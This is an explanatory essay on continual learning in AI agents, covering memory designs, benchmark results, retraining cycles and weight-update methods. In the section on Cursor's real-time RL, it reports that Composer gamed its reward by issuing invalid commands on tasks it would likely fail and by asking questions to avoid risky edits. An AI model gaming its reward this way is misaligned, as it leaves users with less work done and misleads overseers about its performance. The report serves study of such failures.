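Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, accepts that models can learn a little in context but argues that imitating human text cannot teach them to learn continually as people do. Byrnes's examples of real continual learners are AlphaZero, a program that mastered board games by playing against itself, and a person who has spent twenty years in a new career. Both change permanently, build new knowledge on old, and discover things nobody has demonstrated.

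The argument rests on a thought experiment about a deep Q-network, a neural network that learns an Atari game by trial and error, adjusting its weights over about a million steps. Suppose developers train a transformer to predict this network's moves at every stage as it improves, and then freeze the transformer's weights. To keep imitating the network, the transformer would have to work out the effects of all those weight changes using only the temporary numbers it computes as it reads.

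An ideal predictor that could consider every possible program would eventually find the right learning algorithm. A transformer is limited to the closest match among its own possible settings, and Byrnes doubts that any of them contains a second, full-scale learning algorithm. Byrnes also thinks that letting the model reason in writing for thousands of steps would not help.

Under this claim, a model can imitate a person as they are today, or as they would be after a month of studying an unfamiliar branch of mathematics, but it cannot imitate the studying itself, at least not in a way that would extend to years spent building a new field. Byrnes adds that no system of notes could replace the twenty years of learning that turn a 15-year-old into a world expert.

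One reader asked why a system that stores new facts in a database and uses them later doesn't count as a learner, when it could in principle fill the database with a thousand textbooks that nobody has written yet. Byrnes doesn't mind what people call this, but distinguishes keeping track of information from acquiring new ways of thinking. The reader's objection has some force when the concern is productivity, because a good textbook can contain new ways of thinking. But it doesn't settle whether a model with fixed weights could write those textbooks, or understand them if their subject were far from anything in its training.

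Another reply was based on the conjecture that in-context learning approximates Bayesian inference, the standard rule for revising beliefs given new evidence. If so, the only obstacle might be how much a model can absorb at once, and developers could get around it by training a new model on what instances had worked out. Byrnes answers that inference can only choose among hypotheses the model can represent, and that a longer context window doesn't add any. With retraining, he says, the program that updates the weights would be doing the continual learning. Another reader pointed to methods that quickly turn text into small weight updates. These methods would avoid the limits of a frozen model, but they wouldn't show that Byrnes is wrong about those limits.

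The argument also applies only to imitation, whereas developers now train models by reinforcement learning as well, rewarding them for completing tasks. A model trained this way can use any procedure in its reasoning and notes that leads to a good result, without having to copy how a person or a Q-network learns. Byrnes could still object that fixed weights limit what any such procedure can achieve.

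The results from 2026 show most directly that a frozen model can discover things that were not in its training data, which supposedly only real learners can do. In the private games, GPT-6 Astra worked out what to do without instructions or an expert to copy. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics.

This evidence barely tests the premise that fixed weights limit how much a model can learn within one task. Byrnes already allows for learning on the scale of a puzzle game. The curves in *EdgeBench* could flatten because frozen models run out of room to learn, or because the remaining points are harder to earn, which would slow even a perfect learner. ByteDance's longest runs lasted 72 hours, and none required an instance to master one new body of knowledge and then build a second on top of it.

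## Can written memory carry experience from one instance to the next?

The simplest way to pass on an instance's experience is to save everything it read and wrote and load that text into the next instance's context window. Both instances then have the same weights and the same context, so they are equally likely to make any given next move. A departing employee cannot hand over a job this completely. But this works only while the record fits in the window, and a longer record takes more computation to process. After weeks of work, the model or the harness has to leave out most of the record.

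A memory system selects what to record and retrieves it when it is useful. Suppose an agent answering questions about a retailer's database discovers that electronics prices are in cents, while all other prices are in dollars. The agent, or a program that reads its output, has to choose to record this fact. The system then stores it, perhaps as a line in a file. When another instance gets a question about prices, the system has to retrieve the line, and the instance has to divide electronics prices by 100. If the retailer later converts everything to dollars, some instance has to notice that the note is out of date and correct it.

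A lesson can be lost at any of the five steps. If each step succeeded 90% of the time, independently of the others, about 59% of lessons (0.9^5) would get through all five. The common designs divide the steps differently between the model and the surrounding software.

| Design | What it keeps | How it reaches the next instance |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | Everything, while it fits | The harness loads all of it |
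| Running notes | A text that the model keeps updating as it works | The harness loads the whole text before each step |
| Skill files | Instructions for one kind of task, sometimes with scripts | The agent opens a file that seems to match the task |
| Retrieval database, such as Mem0 | Short facts that a program extracts at each step | A program searches for the most relevant entries |
| Evolving playbook, such as ACE | A growing collection of strategies, updated after each task | The playbook becomes part of the context |

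ACE is partly a response to a weakness of running notes. Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) explain in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* that a model repeatedly rewriting a text tends to shorten it and lose detail. ACE therefore adds to and edits its playbook instead of rewriting it from scratch.

### A test with something to discover

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) compares these designs on six tasks, each a series of problems in a single environment. The problems in a series share a structure that the agent could not have learned in training and has to discover. Two or three experts in each field checked that the tasks were realistic and that early discoveries should help with later problems. Most tasks change partway through.

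| Task | Problems | What the agent can learn | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring radio spectrum | 90 scans | Which channels are in use, including those silent at the moment | More channels become active |
| Fixing software bugs | 19 bug reports | Where the relevant code is and which tests to run | A second code repository replaces the first |
| Forecasting a fictional disease | 20 datasets | Which traits predict survival | Each of five studies measures different variables in a biased sample |
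| Querying a database | 40 questions | Table structure, names and units | A migration alters tables and columns halfway |
| Playing poker | 120 hands | Each opponent's fixed habits | The opponent changes four times |
| Forecasting furniture sales | 12 years | Growth rates by product and city | The store with visible data rotates, and irrelevant columns come and go |

A high score on these tasks does not prove that a system learned anything, because a strong model may do well on every problem from a fresh start. Asawa and colleagues therefore ran each system with and without its accumulated experience to measure the gain. For a single problem t, it is:

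g(t) = r(t, with experience) − r(t, fresh)

Here r is the score. Poker winnings and forecast errors have different scales, so they divided the average gain on each task by the most that the system could have gained:

normalized gain = (R − R₀) / (R_max − R₀)

R is the system's average score with experience, R₀ is its average score without it, and R_max is the maximum possible score. A result of 25% means experience raised the average score by a quarter of the difference between R₀ and R_max.

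In the database task, the agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries before it answers. A correct answer after q queries scores 1 − q/15, and a wrong one scores zero. The eighth question is how many verified purchases the electronics data contain. An agent that already knows the names of the right table and column needs one query and scores 0.93. A fresh agent that needs three queries to find them scores 0.80, so the gain is 0.13. If the fresh agent gets the answer wrong, the gain is 0.93. Fresh runs of the top-ranked system often scored zero, and much of its gain on this task came from avoiding failures rather than saving queries.

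Over all 40 questions, Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent, here running Claude Sonnet 4.6) scored 22.05 points with experience and 8.20 without. The normalized gain is:

(22.05 − 8.20) / (40 − 8.20) ≈ 43.6%

After question 20, the database changes. Electronics products get a new column with updated prices, but the old column stays. An instance that follows its earlier notes can still run its query without an error, but it reports an outdated price. Other changes include the loss of some rows from a table and 30% of the values from a date column.

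### Keeping everything usually did best

The simplest method, keeping the full history in context, had the highest average gain across the six tasks. The fairest comparisons are between systems that used the same model. The costs below are for one run through all six tasks.

| Model | Memory | Normalized gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full history | 25.4% ± 3.6 | $30.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code, which summarizes long conversations | 23.9% ± 5.7 | $38.60 |
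| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Running notes | 18.2% ± 3.4 | $31.50 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18.30 |
| GPT-5.4 | Full history | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $62.80 |
| GPT-5.4 | Running notes | 7.8% ± 3.0 | $14.30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Running notes | 9.4% ± 3.0 | $13.30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Full history | 6.2% ± 3.8 | $15.20 |

ACE cost more than three times as much as full history with the same model and gained less than half as much. Mem0 tied with full history at the same price, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better with notes, though within the margin of error. Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain in-context learning beats dedicated memory systems, which is too strong for these last two cases.

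The gains also varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 gained more than full history on the database and software bug tasks, but only about half as much on the radio spectrum task, possibly because that task has 13 channels to report at every scan and Mem0 supplied only the ten most relevant memories at a time. For Sonnet 4.6, running notes were the best method on sales forecasts, where they closed 75% of the distance to a perfect score. But notes hurt its results at poker, where it won 317 big blinds (the standard betting unit) when it played each hand fresh and 115 when it kept notes on its opponents.

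Notes did have an advantage immediately after a change. Asawa and colleagues measured the gain on the first problem after each change, where only older experience can help, separately from the gain on the problems that followed. Sonnet 4.6 with running notes gained the most on the first problem but was slower to adapt afterwards. ACE and full history with GPT-5.4 carried over almost nothing from before a change. A selective summary may therefore carry general lessons into new circumstances better, even if it loses details that would have helped in the old ones.

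It is hard to say whether a gain of 25% is large, because the benchmark has no human scores for comparison and its maximum is partly out of reach. A perfect database score would require correct answers without any exploratory queries, even on the first question. The series are also short, at 12 to 120 problems. The models date from spring 2026 or earlier, before Anthropic's Claude Fable series, and none of the systems updated its weights.

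### Where lessons get lost

Choosing what to record is a serious weakness for AI models. In *SkillLearnBench*, Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this on 100 variants of 20 kinds of task, such as filling in court forms and fixing security bugs. A model wrote skill files after seeing one variant of a task, and an agent running Sonnet 4.6 then tried every variant with those files. The agent succeeded 10.2% of the time without files and 74.5% with human-written files. With model-written files, it averaged between 27% and 31%, depending on the method. The best combination of model and method reached 38.8%, which closes about 45% of the gap between having no files and having human-written ones.

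That gap is probably somewhat exaggerated, because Zhong and colleagues kept only variants that an agent had solved at least once with the human files and usually failed without them. But the files also differed greatly in content, with the human files covering 93% of the points that mattered for solving the task and the model-written files covering about 40%.

Almost all of the improvement came from writing down a plan beforehand, not from experience. When models wrote the files in a single pass without trying the task, the agent's success rate rose to 30.4%. When they tried the task with their first draft and then revised it, the rate reached 31.1%, less than one point higher.

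In a test on office tasks where a model revised its own instructions, accuracy rose after the first revision and then fell sharply with further ones, because the model rearranged the instructions without finding out what was missing. When a teacher with access to the human files answered the model's questions, accuracy kept rising through the fourth round. An aircraft worker whose part did not fit soon heard about it from the next crew, but an instance that reviews its own work may get no such correction.

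Storing written memory is easy, but retrieving it gets harder as the collection grows. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) tests this over longer series than *SkillLearnBench*, with 100 subtasks in each of five fields, and lets the agent revise its skills after every subtask. It compares agents that work through a series in order with agents that take each subtask separately. Working in order generally helped, but on average, keeping earlier work and feedback in context helped about as much as maintaining skill files. The skill files were useful mainly for repeatable procedures and precise outputs. Weaker models built up larger, more fragmented collections of narrow skills. *ContinualSkillBench* also mentions a preliminary test in which retrieving records of past attempts worked less well than keeping the history in context.

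Retrieving a lesson in the wrong place can also do harm. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) describes an agent that repairs code of several recurring kinds. Its average score rose from 0.713 to 0.816 when it could retrieve only lessons from the same kind of repair, although the stored lessons were the same. In a larger set of 27 trials, the agent with this restricted memory scored 0.055 higher than one that never updated its memory and 0.063 higher than one with a shared memory, so the shared memory did slightly worse than no new memories.

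An agent may fail to use a relevant record even when it is already in its context. In the disease task of *Continual Learning Bench*, one agent had seen the variables that defined most of the patient groups in earlier studies. When a later study lacked those variables, the agent decided that the groups did not apply and gave all 28 groups the same survival estimates. Tests of whether a system can find a stored fact would miss this failure. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that evidence of learning must show, in the agent's behaviour, that gains last despite delay and new material, that the agent revises them when conditions change, and that they help with problems it has not seen before.

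Agents can correct their mistakes too little or too much. Asawa and colleagues often saw agents hold on to an early mistake about the database despite feedback that their answers were wrong. In the sales task, an agent overcorrected. It decided that it had predicted too many sales of one bed frame in New York and forecast about 230 a year for the next five years. A year later, it decided that this forecast had been too low and predicted that sales would grow from 321 to 580.

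Written memory therefore has a different problem from the forgetting that economists measured in factories. A file does not fade, so its λ in the forgetting model is 1, but the facts in it can become false. If 4% of the notes that were still true became false each month, 61% of the original notes would be true after a year, the same share of experience that Lockheed kept at Benkard's estimate of λ. Unlike Lockheed's lost experience, the other 39% would remain in the file and could mislead an instance that read them.

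### Putting the improvement into code

An agent can avoid some of these steps by changing a program instead of writing a note. *‘The Karpathy Loop’* (Kahn, 2026) describes an experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who calls the method autoresearch. An agent edits a program of about 630 lines that trains a small language model. After each edit, it trains the model for a fixed time and keeps the change only if one score improves. In two days the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, which together cut the training time of a somewhat larger model by 11%.

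A new instance that starts from the improved program benefits from all 20 changes without reading about them, much as a new worker benefits from a factory jig. The program contains no record of the roughly 680 experiments that failed. Without a separate log, the next instance may repeat them, and it will not know why the surviving choices were better than the alternatives.

The method also needs a score that is quick to measure and hard to dispute. Karpathy thinks agents could improve any measure that is reasonably efficient to evaluate, or that has a more efficient substitute. Tobias Lütke, head of the e-commerce company Shopify, tried the method overnight on a model for internal company data and reported a 19% improvement after 37 experiments.

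Developers can use a similar loop on an agent's harness, but later changes may undo earlier gains. Wang and colleagues tested this with an agent running GPT-5.5 on difficult computer tasks. Three automatic methods each improved the harness on 12 tasks. The researchers then gave each method the same budget again to improve the harness on those 12 tasks and 10 new ones. GEPA rewrote the agent's instructions, Meta Harness edited the harness code, and RELAI-VCL could change either but rejected any edit that broke something the agent could already do.

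| Method | Success on first 12 tasks | Success on all 22, before second round | Success on all 22, after second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 62.5% | 56.8% | 56.8% |
| GEPA | 70.8% | 54.5% | 72.7% |
| Meta Harness | 66.6% | 68.2% | 59.1% |
| RELAI-VCL | 79.2% | 72.7% | 77.3% |

GEPA expanded the instructions from 5 lines to 103 in the first round, and some of the new text applied only to particular tasks among the first 12. That text helped there but not on the wider set. Meta Harness made general repairs that carried over well, but its second round made the agent worse. Only RELAI-VCL did well at every stage.

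There is only weak evidence that checking old tasks before accepting a change explains these results, although the practice is sensible and routine in software engineering. Wang and colleagues work for RELAI, the company that developed the winning method. The agent also tried each of the 22 tasks only twice, so GEPA fell below the original agent by just one attempt out of 44.

### From one research project to the next

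An agent that improves a program does not necessarily become a better researcher. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested whether experience with one machine learning problem helps an agent with the next. Each problem required the agent to form hypotheses, run experiments and choose a final solution. Five agents worked through series of three to five related problems, with 30 minutes for each problem. In one condition, an agent kept its conversation and files from earlier problems, and in the other it started each problem without them. Another benchmark, AgentCL, also controls the order of tasks to test memory and the ability to combine lessons, using tasks in coding, deep research and language reasoning.

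Experience mostly made the agents faster. With it, Sonnet 4.6 reached its first working solution in 7.7 minutes instead of 16.3, and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.1 instead of 8.5. A quarter of the way through the allotted time, the experienced agents' best solutions were 24 points ahead on a 100-point scale, averaged over the five. The lead shrank to 15.7 points halfway through and 1.2 at the end, as the fresh agents caught up.

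Only Sonnet 4.6 had a clearly better average score with experience than without, a gain of 7.6 points that came almost entirely from two of the nine kinds of problem. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly worse with experience, perhaps because they already did well without it. Even with experience, Sonnet 4.6 scored 77.9, below the 79.9 that Opus 5 scored without any.

For a comparison with factory learning curves, speed matters more than the final score, and Sonnet 4.6 roughly halved its time to a working solution. But a factory's savings continue with each doubling of output. Qin and colleagues looked for a similar pattern by giving GPT-5.4 a forecasting problem after it had worked on two, four or six others. Its first solution beat a fresh agent's by 3.6 points after two problems, 5.5 after four and 5.3 after six. This looks more like an early plateau than a lasting curve, but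 the evidence is weak because each condition was run only once.

Those agents kept everything from their earlier sessions, including working code. To isolate the effect of written lessons, Qin and colleagues ran a second test that gave every problem to a fresh instance. Some instances received cards that earlier instances had written while working on related problems, some received cards from unrelated problems, and some received none. Each card recorded a claim, the evidence for it, the writer's confidence in it, and when the advice might fail.

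Related cards raised Sonnet 4.6's final score by 14.7 points over no cards, but unrelated cards raised it by 14.9. For GPT-5.4, the increases were 5.0 and 4.8 points. Either the useful part of the cards was general advice about how to run experiments, or the differences are partly chance, since each model tried only four problems. Related cards did give three of the four models a better first solution than unrelated cards did.

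Individual runs show how the same kind of card can help or hurt. On a solar power problem, an agent running either GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.6 Sol (both ran in the same harness) read that a simple seasonal model had worked before. It checked the new data, found that the daily pattern repeated every 288 readings instead of 96, and adjusted the method. Its first solution had less than half the error of an instance with unrelated cards. On an electricity problem, Sonnet 4.6 read cards that closely matched the new data and recommended one type of model. It had a working version after 9.2 minutes, compared with 21.4 for an instance with unrelated cards, but it explored little beyond that and finished with a larger error.

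Opus 5 applied a sound lesson too strictly. On its first problem in one series, it started a long set of experiments before saving anything and had nothing to submit at the deadline. It then made a rule to save a valid answer within about three minutes. On a later problem it followed the rule, made only two submissions and scored 0.978, while a fresh instance made eight and scored 0.998. Other programs were competing for the same computer during this series, so the rule may not explain the whole difference.

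### Sharing lessons and mistakes

Human organizations spread new skills slowly, through training and practice. AI instances with the same weights can all use a lesson as soon as one of them writes it to a shared file. Because they share weights, they also interpret the lesson in much the same way.

Such a team can be large. In September 2026, dozens of Anthropic's agents took 11 days to write the first complete computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second effort, in which 1,000 agents with general tools and a shared database reproduced such a proof. This took 30 hours, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

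That is almost nine times as fast, but it is not a learning curve in Wright's sense. A hundred agents working for 11 days would have used at most about 26,000 agent-hours, while a thousand working for 30 hours would have used 30,000, so the larger team probably did at least as much work in total. It also ran on a newer model. The shared database may have been essential for coordinating so many agents, but the difference in speed does not show how much they learned from it.

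A wrong lesson spreads just as quickly. Suppose a note has a 90% chance of being right. It saves each reader 10 minutes if it is right and costs 60 minutes if it is wrong. On average, each reader gains:

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3 minutes

If half an hour of testing would reveal whether the note is wrong, testing it and removing it if wrong would save each reader an average of 0.1 × 60 = 6 minutes. Testing takes more time than it saves if only one instance will read the note, breaks even with five readers, and saves about 100 hours with a thousand. Entries therefore deserve more checking when more instances share the memory.

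This calculation treats the readers' losses as separate, but errors can compound when one instance uses another's output as evidence. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) warns that quirks harmless in a single agent may combine into unwanted results across many. Qin and colleagues point out that misleading or malicious text from one task could likewise affect later ones. They suggest recording each lesson's source and the conditions under which it applies, so that later instances can revise it when they have better evidence.

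Mistakes in shared memory can also go unnoticed. If every instance reads in a note that one type of model works best, few will try another, and the team may never produce the evidence that would correct the note. A developer can guard against this by starting some instances without the memory. Their results also supply R₀, the fresh score used in the gain formula.

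## How do retraining and continual learning put experience into the weights?

An instance benefits from a lesson in a shared file only if it finds the lesson and applies it correctly. If developers put the lesson into the weights instead, every new instance has it from the start, without searching for it or using room in the context window. They do this mainly by retraining, so the weights improve in steps, from one version to the next.

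Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, with version 5.1 in between. Its average retraining cycle over that period was therefore about two and a half months. But a lesson can take longer than one cycle to reach users. Suppose a developer releases a version every T months, and each release comes L months after the developer stopped collecting data for it. A lesson from just before the cut-off waits L months, and one from just after it waits L + T, so on average:

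average wait = L + T/2

If a model is retrained every 2.5 months, a lesson waits an average of 1.25 months for the next round to begin. If training and testing then take three months, the lesson reaches the deployed weights after an average of 4.25 months. Until then, a memory system has to supply it.

### From a work record to new weights

Suppose an instance repairs a program for a customer. The harness saves the transcript, with every command and its result. A filter removes duplicates, private information and sessions that broke off halfway. A grader then scores the remaining transcripts, for instance by whether the repaired program passes its tests or whether the customer keeps the change. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, each action a then changes the weights by:

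ΔW = η × reward × ∇log P(a | C, W)

The last term is the direction of weight change that makes that action more likely in that context, and η sets the step size. A negative reward moves the weights the opposite way. Finally, the developer tests the new version against the old one and releases it if it is better.

*Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* considers a hypothetical in which Anthropic midtrains its coding agent every month on successful sessions. It argues that this might produce very powerful coding agents but would not be continual learning. For a comparison with factories, the label matters less than how long the cycle takes and how much of the experience gets past the filter and the grader.

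### Experience, or more compute and better methods?

A new version may also be better because its developer used more compute, better methods or more artificial practice tasks. To isolate the effect of experience, a developer could train the same model twice with equal compute, once with records of deployed work and once without. Only the developer has the records needed to do this, and published accounts usually don't separate these causes.

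Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, has disclosed more than most about how it trains its models. Several things improved Composer 2.5, its latest coding model for which details are available. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Cursor started with Kimi 2.5, whose weights another company had published, trained it further on a large collection of code, and then used reinforcement learning in a simulated version of its own harness. Cursor also used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it had for Composer 2. Some of these tasks began with deleting a feature from a real codebase. Cursor has not disclosed the additional training data, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement came from users' work.

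The most relevant measurements of how research skill changes between versions have the same limitation. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well 20 models released since 2023 choose experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight machine learning problems for the test, such as selecting training data. Each model proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same one for every model, ran the experiments. An attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on an H100, a type of AI chip. At least two human experts tried each problem under the same conditions, and the best human attempt became the baseline.

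The main measure is how much computing the model needs to match the expert:

compute multiplier = expert's chip-hours to reach a score / model's chip-hours to reach it

If an expert needs 40 hours and a model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average multiplier, 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Among leading models, the multiplier has doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. The final scores, which don't account for how much computing a model used, have doubled about every 14.6 months throughout.

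At those rates, a model released five months after another would need about a third as much computing to reach the same result (2^(5/3) ≈ 3.2), but its final score would be only about 27% higher (2^(5/14.6) ≈ 1.27). Qin and colleagues similarly found that keeping experience from earlier research problems made agents faster but did not improve most agents' final results.

Nearly all the models ran in the same simple harness with the same coding agent, so most of the improvement must come from the models themselves. It may not have come from earlier research work, though. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest it may be a by-product of general progress, because developers may not yet be training for this skill directly. The trend is also not a learning curve in Wright's sense, because its horizontal axis is the release date rather than the amount of work done. Nobody outside the companies knows how much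 work each model's training records covered.

More thinking may also replace some retraining. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep reasoning while its experiments ran, it became an estimated 1.38 times as efficient, equal to about 1.4 months of improvement at the recent rate. Total costs rose by 53%, and the margin of error is wide enough that efficiency may not have improved at all.

Training had not put some habits of experienced researchers into the weights. The strongest human experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs and later ignored any improvement smaller than that, but Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. The tasks gave quick, reliable scores, which much research lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four tasks are too few for the drop to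 be statistically significant.

### Learning from users within hours

The retraining cycle can be much shorter than a few months. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day, and feedback on each suggestion is almost immediate, because the programmer either accepts it or doesn't. Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next update.

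In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Training favours showing a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the one before it, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but were interrupted about a fifth less often, so the model had mainly learned when not to make a suggestion.

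Frequent releases are part of Cursor's method because the formula for the weight change is correct only for actions that the current weights produced. After each update, Cursor needs new records, since the old ones came from a slightly different model.

In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues apply the approach to a full coding agent. Each cycle takes about five hours and involves turning billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards, adjusting all the weights, and testing for regressions before release. In a comparison between groups of users, the updated Composer 1.5 did slightly better than the version without these updates. Its edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the codebase, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and responses came 10.3% faster.

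This comparison comes closer than *TasteVal* to measuring what deployed experience contributes, because it involves one model and one kind of update. But Jackson and colleagues do not report how many updates or how much computing produced the gain, so nobody can calculate a saving per doubling of experience.

The gain also depends on the grader. At first, Cursor threw away examples in which Composer had issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail and thereby avoid a penalty. Later it began to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Engineers noticed that it was editing less and changed the reward.

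Research would be harder to put through such a loop. Composer's users usually respond within an hour of an edit, but a research result may take weeks to check, and faster training cannot shorten that wait. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge a finished piece of work rather than a single edit.

### Why new training can erase old abilities

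Catastrophic forgetting occurs because a network uses many of the same weights for different tasks. Imagine a tiny network that predicts delivery times in days by adding a handling weight, which it uses for all parcels, to either a domestic or an overseas transport weight. It correctly predicts two days for domestic parcels but predicts one day for overseas parcels, which take three.

If a developer now trains the model only on overseas parcels, each step raises the handling and overseas weights equally, because both contributed to the error. Training stops when their sum is three.

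| State of the network | Handling | Domestic transport | Overseas transport | Domestic prediction (correct: 2) | Overseas prediction (correct: 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| All weights trained on overseas parcels | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Only the overseas weight trained | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| All weights trained on both kinds | 1.67 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 2 | 3 |

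The network now gets domestic parcels wrong, although nobody trained it on false information about them. It had enough weights to get both answers right, but the training data contained no domestic parcels to correct the change.

Training on both kinds of parcel avoids the problem. This remedy, called replay, is common and effective, but it requires training on more old material as the model's experience grows. Covering everything a large model can do is also hard, so researchers have looked for ways to avoid the problem while training on new material alone.

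### Changing only a few weights

Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, do something similar to training only the overseas weight, in a language model with 1.3 billion weights. They replaced one of its layers with a memory of a million slots. The model reads only a few of these for any given word, and training changes the slots that matter most for the new material. Each slot's score is:

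score = (slot's share of reads on the new material) × log(1,001 / (1 + n))

Here n is the number of batches of ordinary text, out of 1,000, in which the model also read that slot. If it read the slot in every batch, the logarithm is zero and the slot does not change. This protects slots that hold grammar and other general knowledge.

Researchers taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one after another, then tested it on a different set of general-knowledge questions. Updating all the weights cut its score on those questions by 89%. LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights, cut it by 71%. The sparse method, which updated 500 slots at a time, cut it by only 11%, and the model learned at least as many new facts. With a gentler training algorithm, the model forgot less under the two standard methods but also learned less.

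Lin and colleagues tested only factual learning, and they admit that searching a file is the natural solution for that today. It remains unclear whether an agent could improve at coding this way, or how the method would affect larger models. Developers might not have to build the memory in from the start, though. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to models that have finished their main training, and it also reports fast learning with little forgetting.

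### Turning in-context learning into weights

Self-distillation uses in-context learning to produce the training signal. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) use a model with an expert's worked example, d, in its context to teach the same model without the example. The student answers a question x, and training moves its word probabilities, P(y | x, W), towards the teacher's, P(y | x, d, W). Because the student practises on its own answers and the teacher is nearly the same model, the weights do not have to move far.

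Most of the experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion weights. On a test of choosing the right software tool, it solved 42% of problems alone and 100% when given demonstrations, so the model with demonstrations was a good teacher for the model without them. The researchers then trained one model on chemistry questions, tool use and medical reasoning, in that order. With self-distillation, it kept each earlier skill while learning the next, whereas with ordinary training on the demonstrations, its performance on each skill fell once training moved on.

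They also taught it about natural disasters that happened after its original training. It answered 89% of direct questions with every detail correct, compared with 80% after ordinary training. On questions that used the facts indirectly, such as which countries had needed humanitarian aid, the figures were 98% and 80%.

The method depends on how well the model learns in context. It did worse than ordinary training in a 3-billion-weight model but better by four points at 7 billion and seven at 14 billion, which is encouraging for larger models. It takes about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary training and four times as long. Shenfeld and colleagues did not test learning from flawed demonstrations or users' conversations, and they tested only three skills, far fewer than an employee picks up in a year.

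An agent's own work records rarely include an expert's answer, but they contain error messages. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) describes a variant of self-distillation in which the teacher model receives such feedback instead of the correct answer. Cursor used a related technique for Composer 2.5. Text feedback changed the model's probabilities for a single turn, and training then adjusted the weights to move the model towards those probabilities.

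### Letting a model write its own lessons

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a method in which a model writes its own training data. The model reads a passage and lists its implications, and a program trains a small set of added weights on that list. Reinforcement learning then rewards the lists that most improve the model's answers when the passage is no longer in its prompt.

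Training Qwen2.5-7B on the passage itself raised its accuracy only from 32.7% to 33.5%. Training on lists it wrote itself raised accuracy to 39.7%, and lists by GPT-4.1, a much larger model, raised it to 46.3%. After two rounds of reinforcement learning, the small model's own lists worked about as well as GPT-4.1's, at 47.0%. Rewriting experience into a form that is easy to learn therefore helped far more than training on it directly. An engineer does something similar when turning a factory worker's complaint into a clear instruction.

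SEAL has no special protection against forgetting, and the model's accuracy on earlier passages gradually declined as it learned new ones. Grading one list takes 30 to 45 seconds because it requires retraining and testing the model. Two rounds with 50 passages and five lists per passage require 500 trials, or about four to six hours if they run one at a time. Each passage also needs questions with known answers, which records of real work usually lack.

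### Training on the text at hand

Test-time training updates a model's weights while it reads. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) have a model predict each next word of a document, measure its errors, and use them to adjust some of its weights after every thousand or so tokens. Only certain layers in the last quarter of the network change, and each has a fixed layer beside it that preserves what the model learned in its original training. The developer prepares the model by training it to make good predictions after these updates.

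In models of up to 3 billion weights, the method predicted text slightly better than a standard transformer across documents of up to 128,000 tokens, and it processed the longest ones 2.7 times as fast. But it retained the gist of a text better than the details. When a pass-key was hidden in a text of 128,000 tokens, the standard model found it 99% of the time and the new method found it 6% of the time. That would be a serious weakness in an agent that needs the exact name of a database column.

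The initial training was also 3.4 times slower on short texts, which make up most of that training. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) avoids much of this extra training time by adding test-time training to existing models of 0.6 to 8 billion weights. However, in Tandon and colleagues' experiments the model starts each document from the same initial weights, so the technique replaces part of the context window but does not yet carry experience between jobs.

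These experiments show that a model's weights can be updated without destroying its old abilities, at least in small models that learn facts or short tasks. None of them tested whether an agent that worked on a project for a month, and was then trained on the records, did the next project faster.

### Are usable methods waiting for someone to deploy them?

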